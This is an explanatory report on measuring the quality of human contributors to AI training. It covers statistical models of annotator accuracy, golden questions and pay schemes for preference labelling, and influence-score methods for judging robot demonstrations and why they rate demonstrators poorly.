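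The correction fails if the first annotator's abusive posts are also more sarcastic. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes an item's true label is the only thing about the item that affects an annotator's answer. The model therefore treats all abusive posts as equally difficult, and errors caused by sarcasm make the annotator look less skilled.

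Later models gave each item its own difficulty. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a_m - d_i$$

where $a_m$ is the annotator's skill and $d_i$ is the item's difficulty. An annotator with a skill of 2 has an 88 percent chance of labelling an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 73 percent chance at difficulty 1.

The analyst has to infer difficulty from the annotators' answers, which works only if annotators answer some of the same items. Suppose a specialist with a skill of 2 gets only items of difficulty 1, and a generalist with a skill of 1 gets only items of difficulty −1. The specialist will be right 73 percent of the time and the generalist 88 percent. They would get the same scores if every item had difficulty 0 and the specialist had a skill of 1 and the generalist 2. More data of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. *Crowdsourcing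 via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) called it unclear whether data can determine a single solution for these richer models.

### What shared items reveal

The simplest case shows how an analyst can measure accuracy without an answer key. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Write an annotator's accuracy as $(1+c_m)/2$, so that $c_m$ is 0 for someone flipping a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If two annotators make errors independently, they give the same label with probability

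$$\frac{1+c_1c_2}{2}$$

Three annotators form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 74 percent of their shared items, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. Then $c_1c_2$ is 0.48, $c_1c_3$ is 0.32 and $c_2c_3$ is 0.24. It follows that $c_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32/0.24 = 0.64$, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and the first annotator's accuracy is 90 percent. The others come out at 80 and 70 percent. (The equations also fit if all three are wrong that often, so the analyst has to assume that annotators generally beat chance.)

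If the second and third annotators never label the same item, the third equation is missing and many solutions fit. Ibrahim and colleagues show that for the full Dawid–Skene model, an annotator doesn't have to label everything but must share items with several others. For each class, at least one of those others must rarely give that label to items from other classes. Managers don't know in advance which annotators meet this condition, so the study suggests distributing items so that every pair of annotators shares some. Fifty annotators form 1,225 pairs, so if three people label each item, giving every pair 20 shared items takes about 8,200 items.

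The project must also record who labelled each item. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often collect three to five labels per item without identifiers that link each annotator's labels across items.

Independence is a more fragile assumption than overlap. Suppose the second and third annotators both tend to favour longer answers, which raises their agreement with each other from 62 to 74 percent without changing anyone's true accuracy. The same equations then estimate the second annotator's accuracy at 92 percent and the other two at 78. For the first annotator, who is the most accurate of the three, that is a drop of 12 points.

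### Checking preferences against an expert

Liu and colleagues use a simpler model for preference data. An annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a pair that the annotator reads carefully, the chance of preferring the first answer is $p$, the share of the population who would prefer it. An expert prefers it with probability $p_e$. The strength of their shared preference on that pair is

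$$c = 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

and its average over all pairs, $\bar c$, can be called their alignment. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

When preferences are weak, with an alignment of 0.2, an annotator with full attention agrees with the expert 60 percent of the time, and one with 80 percent attention agrees 58 percent of the time. Alignment would be this low if the expert and a careful annotator each had a 72 percent chance of choosing the more popular answer. When preferences are clear, with an alignment of 0.8, the figures are 90 and 82 percent. To tell full attention from 80 percent attention, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, a manager would have to check about 200 items when preferences are clear and about 6,500 when they are weak.

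Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible test could do on four public datasets, using models trained to predict preferences in place of the true population. On three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the test needed 100 to 500 checked items per annotator to reduce errors to a reasonable level. It needed far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most preferences are clear. These figures are optimistic because they assume the tester knows the true preference probability for every pair. A tester who knew this could give more weight to surprising answers, whereas a simple agreement rate counts every disagreement equally.

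If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a reliable weekly assessment would require checking a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible. They point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, although someone would then have to assess the experts. Assessing annotators over a longer period would require fewer checks each week. Thirty checks a week add up to 300 in ten weeks, which may be enough if the annotator's attention stays steady.

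They are even more pessimistic about rating annotators by downstream performance, and think it nearly impossible to rate one annotator reliably this way. Developers often add AI-generated data to the human labels, and nobody knows exactly how label quality affects model performance. One annotator's effect is also tiny. If an annotator supplies 1 percent of the labels and guesses on a fifth of them, those guesses make up only 0.2 percent of the dataset. The link is easier to see for whole datasets. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which noisier preference labels led to worse models for summarising and dialogue.

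### Choosing golden questions

One remedy is to check annotators on pairs where almost everyone agrees. With an alignment of 0.98, full attention gives 99 percent agreement and 80 percent attention gives 89 percent, and about 50 items are enough to tell the two levels of attention apart. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends that such questions have highly certain answers and that they look like the ordinary items, so that annotators don't save their effort for them. It recommends using between a few tens and a hundred of these questions.

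A reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, can find candidates with little human effort, and experts can then screen those candidates. The study ranked the pairs in six preference datasets by how certain a reward model was about them. In most of the datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

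The two criteria can conflict. In a dataset like PKU, where most pairs are close calls, a pair with an obvious answer may stand out. Easy questions also measure attention better than judgement. An annotator who reads carefully but misses subtle errors will pass, because in the model, annotators differ only in attention.

The study tested its approach on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each annotator picked the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay if they got both golden questions right. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked like the other seven. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular reply.

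| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other items, both golden right | Accuracy on other items, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Carries an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The study concludes that realistic golden questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but the evidence is weak. With 45 people in each condition and seven ordinary questions per person, the standard error of the four-point difference between the gaps is roughly five points. One question also instructed annotators to choose a reply that explained how to make an ex-partner feel bad, although their main task was to choose the safer reply. A careful person could fail that question by doing the main task. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment also can't show whether golden questions make people work harder.

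### Asking the same question twice

The self-consistency checks that Liu and colleagues propose need no expert, because the manager simply repeats a random sample of an annotator's items. If the annotator flips coins, the two answers match half the time. A careful annotator may also change their mind, and the model represents this as a probability $\delta$ that the second answer is no better than a guess. The two answers match with probability

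$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

This is the expert formula with $1-\delta$ in place of alignment, so repeating items takes fewer checks whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar c$. The table compares the methods. The last column uses a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

| Check | Full attention | 80% attention | Items needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, weak preferences ($\bar c = 0.2$) | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |
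| Expert, clear preferences ($\bar c = 0.8$) | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| Golden questions ($\bar c = 0.98$) | 99% | 89% | 50 |
| Repeated items ($\delta = 0.1$) | 95% | 86% | 110 |

When preferences are weak, repeated items look far better than comparison with an expert, but only if annotators who disagree with one another each give consistent answers. Suppose careful annotators have no settled opinion on these pairs and choose afresh each time, with a 72 percent chance of picking the more popular answer. Their two answers will match $0.72^2 + 0.28^2$, or about 60 percent, of the time. They agree with the expert at the same rate, so repeated items lose their advantage.

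People do contradict themselves on such questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar items that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators judge how harmful a prompt is, 16.7 percent of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. That figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, and a change in wording could reasonably change some people's answers. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues report that even annotators who had passed attention checks were inconsistent, so the inconsistencies don't all reflect carelessness.

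Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study does not establish whether such filtering improves the resulting model.

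Self-consistency checks miss people who take shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer, and anyone who consistently reads the instructions in an unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. That annotator's answers may be careful and stable, but they measure a different quality from the others' answers. To find such cases, a manager has to ask annotators how they understand the criterion or look for groups who respond differently to particular items.

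Perfect consistency can be a warning sign. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully attentive annotator should contradict about 5 of 100 earlier answers, and has only a 0.6 percent chance of contradicting none. This fits what Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets that included known spammers. Most spammers' answers had about the same spread as everyone else's, and the minority who stood out tended to repeat a fixed answer instead of choosing at random. Liu and colleagues' model treats a careless annotator as answering by coin flip, so it leaves out spammers who repeat a fixed answer, who are the easiest to recognise in practice.

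### A bonus or a rate

A company can use any of these scores to set pay. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, in which an employer can't observe how hard a worker tries. They compare the company's payoff with an ideal case in which it could see each annotator's attention and pay for it directly. One scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score passes a threshold, and the other makes pay rise in proportion to the score. With $n$ checked items, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

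$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for the bonus,} \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ for proportional pay,}$$

where $I$ measures how much each item reveals about attention. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 44 percent of its earlier size with a bonus. No other scheme can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay. These results describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't show which scheme is better with 100 items.

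The difference comes from risk. Annotators in the model dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. With proportional pay, luck averages out across the checked items, so the variance of pay falls in proportion to $1/n$.

With a bonus, extra attention benefits annotators only if it improves their chance of passing. More checks make the test more precise, so annotators can aim closer to the threshold and still expect to pass. With $n$ checks, their safety margin shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Their chance of failing therefore falls slowly, and anyone who fails loses the whole bonus. If annotators could choose only between, say, full attention and none, they couldn't reduce their effort slightly, and the shortfall from a bonus would fall exponentially. Liu and colleagues reasonably assume that people can adjust their attention by small amounts.

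If annotators care only about their average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal even with one check. Its advantage over a bonus may therefore be small when little of an annotator's income is at stake.

Weak preferences make either scheme more expensive. With proportional pay, an extra 10 points of attention raises an annotator's expected agreement with the expert by 4 points when alignment is 0.8, but by only 1 point when it is 0.2. To give the same incentive in the second case, the company must pay four times as much per point of agreement, which makes annotators' pay vary at least four times as much by luck.

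*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* defends threshold bonuses, arguing that they let the company hold annotators close to a stated standard, while proportional pay gives it less control over how attentive they choose to be.

Both analyses assume that annotators choose only how hard to work. In practice, they can also take shortcuts. For example, a company that paid for self-consistency would pay the most to someone who always clicked on the first answer.

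### Disagreement that isn't error

An annotator's rate of agreement with an expert doesn't distinguish carelessness from a different opinion. An agreement rate of 58 percent could come from someone who pays attention 80 percent of the time and has an alignment of 0.2 with the expert, or from someone who always pays attention and has an alignment of 0.16. If an annotator's preferences are mostly the opposite of the expert's, alignment is negative, and reading more carefully lowers the agreement rate.

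Whether such an annotator is doing a bad job depends on whose judgement the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the models to their own preferences, and they chose annotators using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with themselves. This makes sense if annotators are standing in for the researchers, but it removes some of the people whose opinions the project needs if the aim is to learn what the public thinks.

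*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority votes and agreement scores silence minority views, especially on subjective questions such as what counts as toxic. Fleisig and colleagues provide some direct evidence from applying three common filters to a dataset of safety ratings, in which 19 of the 123 annotators were known spammers, and to a survey of online workers, in which 40 of 207 were. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately at any cutoff than removing nobody, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine. On the safety ratings, two of the filters helped slightly when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of annotators. They had only two datasets because most projects don't keep their spammers' answers.

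Another approach is to model the disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: problems with the task or the annotator's work, ambiguity in the text, and differences in perspective. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate mistakes from differences in perspective by letting each group of annotators have its own true label for every item. An annotator who disagrees with the majority is not rated lower if other members of the same group also disagree with it.

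Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. The model's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label per item. So if groups really disagree, a standard model can underestimate the competence of good annotators.

The simulation's assumptions favoured the new model, however. Members of each group held identical opinions, as the model assumes, and spammers answered at random, which Fleisig and colleagues found real spammers rarely do. The model also requires each annotator's group as an input, and it treats disagreement within a group as error. With five labels per item and a minority of one-fifth, an item has on average only one minority label, so the model has little data on the minority's opinion of that item.

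*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by their patterns of agreement, so it doesn't need demographic data. This creates a different risk when rating people, because spammers who all click the first answer agree perfectly with one another and could form their own group.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) trains a small add-on that adjusts a language model to predict each annotator's own labels. The paper notes that such specialised models don't always beat an ordinary model trained on majority labels, partly because most items in the available datasets have a clear majority. Predicting an annotator's labels also doesn't rate the annotator, because a model can learn a lazy habit as easily as a sincere opinion.

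Other recent work still looks for a single answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the underlying true preferences together, much as Dawid and Skene did, and uses the results to train a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that open-ended tasks rarely have one correct response. When a task has no single correct response, an annotator's estimated reliability partly measures how closely their taste matches that of the other annotators.

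## Training experiments that score demonstrations by the model's success

Robot tasks such as putting a spoon in a rack have a clear outcome that developers can use to rate demonstrators, whereas a preference between two chatbot replies may have no correct label. But it is hard to divide a robot's success among the demonstrators, because they all trained the same robot. Since 2025, several research groups have developed ways to score single demonstrations by their effect on the robot. These scores are useful for choosing training data but much less suitable for rating people, mainly because a demonstration's effect depends on what else is in the dataset.

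### Retraining without one person's data

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. The developer trains one model on everyone's demonstrations and another on everyone's except those of demonstrator $j$, then compares the two success rates:

$$C_j = S(\text{everyone}) - S(\text{everyone except } j)$$

A positive $C_j$ means that the robot does better with $j$'s data than without it.

One such comparison proves little, because training is partly random. A model starts from random settings and sees its examples in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues emphasise in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that training twice on the same data can therefore produce different models.

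Suppose a team has ten demonstrators, the success rate varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and removing one person's data lowers it by 2 points on average. Comparing one run with that person's data to one run without it gives a standard error of 4.2 points, about twice the size of the effect. Reducing the standard error to 1 point for every demonstrator takes 18 runs with everyone's data and another 18 without each person's, or 198 in all. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) needed about 15 hours on two graphics cards to fine-tune one large robot model. At that speed, 198 consecutive runs would take about four months.

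Testing the robots adds more error. A robot with a true success rate of 80 percent could easily score 72 or 88 percent in 25 trials.

Comparing averages can also miss part of a demonstrator's contribution. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. A demonstrator whose data made training more consistent in this way would get little credit for it.

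### Influence scores

An influence score estimates the leave-one-out result without retraining. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its average error on the training examples. Each example pulls the parameters in its own direction, and training ideally ends where the pulls balance. The influence score measures how the balance would shift if one example pulled slightly harder, and what that shift would do to a test result $f$:

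$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the direction in which the model's error on example $z$ rises fastest, and $\nabla f$ is the corresponding direction for the test result. $H$ describes how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. Removing $z$ from a dataset of $n$ examples changes $f$ by about $-\Psi(z)/n$.

For instance, suppose a model has one parameter and learns the average of 100 numbers, of which fifty are 1 and fifty are 9. The average is 5. Removing one of the 9s lowers it by 0.0404, close to the influence estimate of 0.04. Removing all fifty 9s lowers the average by 4, but the fifty separate estimates add up to only 2. This gap matters for rating people because one demonstrator usually contributes many examples.

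Neural networks also violate the formula's assumptions, since developers rarely train them until the pulls balance at a single best point. The scores often work anyway, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a possible reason. They prove that, after long enough training, influence scores approximate the results of a more exact method that follows an example's effect through every training step.

### How CUPID links demonstrations to success

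A robot can copy its demonstrators' movements closely on average and still drop the object at the end. Agia and colleagues therefore designed CUPID to score demonstrations by their effect on whole attempts at a task. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the robot $m$ times and record each run as a success ($R = 1$) or a failure ($R = -1$).
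3. For every action the robot took, estimate how much each demonstrated action raised or lowered the probability of taking it.
4. Add up these influences for each demonstration, with a plus sign for successful runs and a minus sign for failed ones.
5. Rank the demonstrations and remove the lowest, or use the same scores to pick the best from a new batch.

As a formula, the score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

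$$\text{score}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\,\in\,\text{run } i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\xi}\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is a situation, $a$ is the action taken in it, and $T$ is the length of a run. Suppose that, after dividing by $T$, a demonstration's total influence is 0.6 in one successful run and 0.2 in one failed run. Its score is (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 0.2. A demonstration with the opposite pattern scores −0.2.

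CUPID uses plus and minus signs because the developer can't directly calculate how a change in the parameters would affect success, which also depends on things like friction and the weight of the object. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows that average success rises when a policy becomes more likely to repeat actions from successful runs and less likely to repeat actions from failed ones. CUPID therefore needs only a record of the runs. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy once.

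Agia and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks and three real ones. The simulated tasks came from RoboMimic, a public benchmark, and had 300 demonstrations each. The robot had to lift a cube ("Lift"), fit a nut onto a peg ("Square") or transport an object with two arms ("Transport"). The real tasks had 120 to 160 demonstrations each. Every demonstration in the study completed its task, so the method had to find differences among successful demonstrations.

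In one real task, TuckBox, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. The demonstrator slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it first in another 40. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID gave low scores to the sliding demonstrations that led to those failures, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials.

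In the Bookshelf task, the robot had to pull a book out horizontally if it stood alone, or vertically if another book lay on top. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed the book standing alone, so the policy mistakenly learned to associate white with pulling horizontally. In tests with a white background, it succeeded 44 percent of the time, and it often failed because it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the success rate was 84 percent.

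With 25 trials each, those rates correspond to 11 and 21 successes. The 40-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain it, although the trials don't measure how much luck in training contributed.

The researchers also varied the number of scoring runs from 1 to 100. On the Lift and Square tasks, 25 to 50 runs were enough to choose datasets with a similar average quality to those chosen with 100 runs. Transport took 50 to 100. Agia and colleagues point out that choosing a good group requires only that most helpful demonstrations rank above most harmful ones, and that estimating each score precisely would take many more runs. Rating a person fairly is closer to estimating a score precisely.

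### Better-looking demonstrations, worse robots

Demonstrations that people judged better did not always train better robots, and this is the finding most relevant to rating demonstrators. In the RoboMimic benchmark, these judgements are effectively ratings of people. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* that the benchmark labels each robot operator as worse, okay or better, and they give every demonstration its operator's label.

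Agia and colleagues removed demonstrations in order of these labels, starting with the lowest. This necessarily raised the average label of the remaining data, but the robots got worse on two of the three tasks. One reason is that a robot can still learn something from a clumsy demonstration. On the Square task, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance. On Lift, about 15 percent of the data was enough for the best performance, so most of the demonstrations made no difference, regardless of who recorded them.

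The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Robots trained on CUPID's choices did at least as well as robots trained on equally large datasets that another method had chosen, even though those datasets had higher average labels. Labels still carried some information. A version of CUPID that gave half the weight to a separate measure of quality did best on the simulated tasks and on a real task, tying a rope in a figure of eight. That version failed on TuckBox because it favoured the smooth sliding movements.

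Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, found something similar with a much larger robot model. They cut the computing time for influence scores from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26, which made it practical to score 2,500 demonstrations across 50 simulated tasks. They also tested six real tasks with 720 demonstrations:

| Data used to train one model for all six tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
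| All demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two-thirds, chosen by expert-defined quality | 47.3% |
| Two-thirds, chosen by influence score | 68.0% |

Each row covers 150 trials, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Choosing by influence clearly beat choosing by expert-defined quality, but the 8-point lead of choosing by influence over using all the data could be due to chance. The small difference between expert-defined quality and random choice could also be due to chance, so this experiment showed no sign that choosing by expert-defined quality is useful.

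### Predictability and resemblance

Influence scores are expensive and complicated, so some methods use a simpler signal. DemInf, the method that Hejna and colleagues developed, ignores outcomes. It scores demonstrations by the mutual information between situations and actions:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H(A)$ is high when the dataset contains many different actions, and $H(A \mid S)$ is low when the situation makes the action easy to predict. A demonstration scores well if it adds variety to the dataset but its actions are predictable from the situation. The reasoning is that a robot can copy predictable behaviour more easily.

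DemInf was good at separating demonstrations that people had labelled high-quality from those labelled low-quality, including in data from untrained members of the public. Filtering with it raised success by more than 10 percent on a simulated task, moving a can. On a real task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than filtering. Hejna and colleagues warn that long pauses can score well because doing nothing is very predictable. On TuckBox, DemInf gave higher scores to sliding, which was more predictable but was the wrong strategy.

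*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes without tracing their causes. Its method, Demo-SCORE, runs the robot at several stages of training and trains a small classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It then keeps the demonstrations that look most like successes. On a simulated peg task, this raised average success from 79.9 to 94.4 percent, and ten runs at each stage were enough to reach 92 percent. On four real tasks, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. The method removed some demonstrations that would have looked fine to a supervisor, such as those in which the person picked up a pen by the edge of its cap.

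Resemblance can mislead when something harmless often accompanies failure. On Bookshelf, most failures happened when a second book lay on top, and Demo-SCORE appears to have treated the second book as the problem. Removing demonstrations that contain it would leave the robot with even fewer examples of the right movement. On TuckBox, the method couldn't work because the original robot had no successes for it to learn from.

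These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. Agia and colleagues wrote their own version of it, and on the real robots they gave it 25 runs from a single stage of training. Chen and colleagues had found that average success on the peg task fell from 94.4 to 88.5 percent when they didn't check the classifier against runs from another stage.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) take a third approach in *Quality over Quantity*. They calculate which demonstrations would most reduce the policy's error on a small set of trusted ones. CUPID averages influence over all the robot's actions, but Lee and colleagues match each demonstrated action only with the trusted action it helps most. They argue that CUPID's averaging adds noise, because a demonstration of turning a screw has little to do with picking up a box. They then average these scores over each whole demonstration, because choosing single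 actions produced too many near-identical moments of grasping.

In a test with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, a robot trained on the ones Lee and colleagues' method selected succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best competing method. On a real task, grasping a banana, the figures were 86.7 and 56.7 percent. Separating failures from successes is easier than the problem CUPID faced, and a manager who already knows which attempts failed can delete them. A harder test used only competent demonstrations of moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum. A robot trained on the highest-scoring half succeeded at moving a banana 93.3 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't test their method directly against CUPID.

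The choice of trusted examples is very important. If they all come from one demonstrator, people who move like that demonstrator will probably score higher than people who do the job equally well in a different style.

### Why the score doesn't describe the demonstrator

Suppose a robot must pick up cups, half of them upright and half on their sides. Ana and Ben each provide excellent, nearly identical demonstrations with upright cups. Cara provides mediocre demonstrations with cups on their sides. The numbers below are invented.

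| Training data | Upright cups | Cups on their sides | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Without Ana | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Without Ben | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Without Cara | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Without Ana and Ben | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| No one | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Leave-one-out retraining gives Ana and Ben a contribution of zero each and Cara 20 points, but dropping both Ana and Ben would lower the model's score by 40 points. A manager who dismissed them for their zero contributions would lose the best demonstrators on the team. Teachers rarely have this problem, because an excellent teacher in the next classroom doesn't reduce how much a class learns from its own teacher.

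Influence scores have the same weakness. The policy already handles upright cups well, so Ana's examples have little influence on it, and adding Ben's score to hers doesn't predict the effect of removing both sets of demonstrations. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that ranking demonstrations one at a time ignores such interactions. The Lift task had real redundancy on this scale, with about 85 percent of its demonstrations unnecessary.

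Research on data valuation offers a partial solution by estimating how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance. One method, Data Shapley, averages a contributor's added value over every possible combination of the other contributors. In the cup example, Ana adds 40 points if Ben is absent and nothing if he is present, so they get 20 points each. Cara also gets 20, and the three shares add up to the full gain of 60. But 20 demonstrators form more than a million combinations, so developers have to estimate the shares from a sample. The shares also still depend on who else contributes. If Dana joins with another copy of Ana and Ben's work, Ana's share falls to about 13 points, even though her own work hasn't changed.

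A score also depends on the test. The sliding demonstrations in TuckBox might well have scored highly with an ordinary bin. The people who recorded them could not have known that someone would later move the weight inside.

Agia and colleagues conclude that the same demonstration may affect two models differently. Data that CUPID had chosen with a small policy also improved a much larger one, π0. Before the filtering, π0 had outperformed the small policy, but afterward it did no better than the small policy and sometimes slightly worse.

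The order of the training data can change a demonstrator's score. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that data seen later has more influence on the final model. If the developer trains on data as it arrives, two demonstrators with identical work could get different scores because one delivered it in March and the other in June. Reshuffling the data and retraining several times would remove this difference, but the scores would no longer describe the model the developer released.

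In a model that learns many tasks, one demonstration can help its own task but harm others. Xu and colleagues rank each demonstration separately for both effects and multiply the results. This is a sensible way to build a balanced dataset, but using it to rate demonstrators would penalise them for how their task interacts with 49 others.

### How stable the scores are

Lee and colleagues ranked the same demonstrations with three different random seeds, the numbers that control the random parts of the process. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and got 0.77. For three rankings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between any two. That is near the top of the range for teachers' ratings in consecutive years, but teachers had new students each year, while the people, demonstrations and task here stayed the same.

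Results for language models are mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the topic, model size and method.

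*LoRIF* (2026) tested how well influence scores predicted the results of retraining GPT-2, an old, small language model, on different parts of its data. The most accurate version reached a correlation of about 0.39 and needed roughly 2,300 gigabytes of storage for 233,000 examples. A version that needed 4 gigabytes reached 0.14. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the preparation alone took 180 hours or more.

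The choice of test questions can matter as much as the training. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the influence scores of two groups of differently labelled examples. Depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers sampled, the result ranged from one group scoring 1.04 standard deviations higher to the other scoring 0.20 higher. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) compared two kinds of influence measure on models that learn from their own attempts. Across three training runs with identical settings, only the first measure beat chance in one run, only the second in another, and both in the third.

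More encouragingly, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that rankings remained highly consistent across seeds, although it traced only one specific mechanism inside a model to the examples behind it. A developer rating people would want to know about general performance, which has many more causes.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added up influence scores by demonstrator and tested whether the totals were right. The closest is *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The 5,000 training tasks were artificial, and the study recorded how a computer program had generated each one, for example whether it had deleted some values or planted a misleading shortcut. These features of the program stand in for demonstrators.

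Removing the 5 percent of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's accuracy measure by 0.013. Removing tasks at random lowered it by 0.002, with a variation of about 0.004. The scores therefore identified a group of tasks that affected accuracy. Verifying the score of a single task this way would have been much harder, because removing 250 of the most influential tasks together changed the result by only about three times the random variation.

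Averaging the scores by source made the rankings slightly more consistent between training runs. The correlation rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for sources in the main results, while the introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86. If errors in the scores were independent, averaging over hundreds of tasks should have removed most of them. The modest improvement may mean either that a training run shifts the scores of similar tasks together, much as a disturbance affects a whole class, or that the sources differed little in their true effects. In the first case, collecting more demonstrations from each person would not make their ratings much more reliable, and the developer would have to repeat the training instead.

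Bouadi and colleagues also found that a score can look plausible without being accurate. When they looked for the causes of errors involving shortcuts, the TracIn method ranked more shortcut tasks at the top than their main method did, but removing TracIn's top-ranked tasks changed the model less. A manager who checked only whether the high-scoring demonstrations looked relevant could pick the worse method.

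### What a fair rating of demonstrators would need

The manager should first assign scenes and tasks to demonstrators at random. If one person had recorded all 60 Bookshelf demonstrations with a white background and a single book, that person would have received a low rating for following the schedule. Each demonstration would have been correct, but together they caused the robot's mistake. Random assignment would keep one person from getting all the scenes of one kind, as it does for annotators. The manager should also decide in advance whether demonstrators may choose their own method, so that someone who slides a bin because the instructions require it doesn't lose points for it.

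Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, but also varying who is on the team can reduce it. No one appears to have published such an experiment for rating demonstrators, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a developer has 20 demonstrators and can do 100 training runs, and luck in training again has a standard deviation of 3 points. Leave-one-out retraining would allow about five runs with the full team and five without each person, so the estimate of each person's contribution would have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

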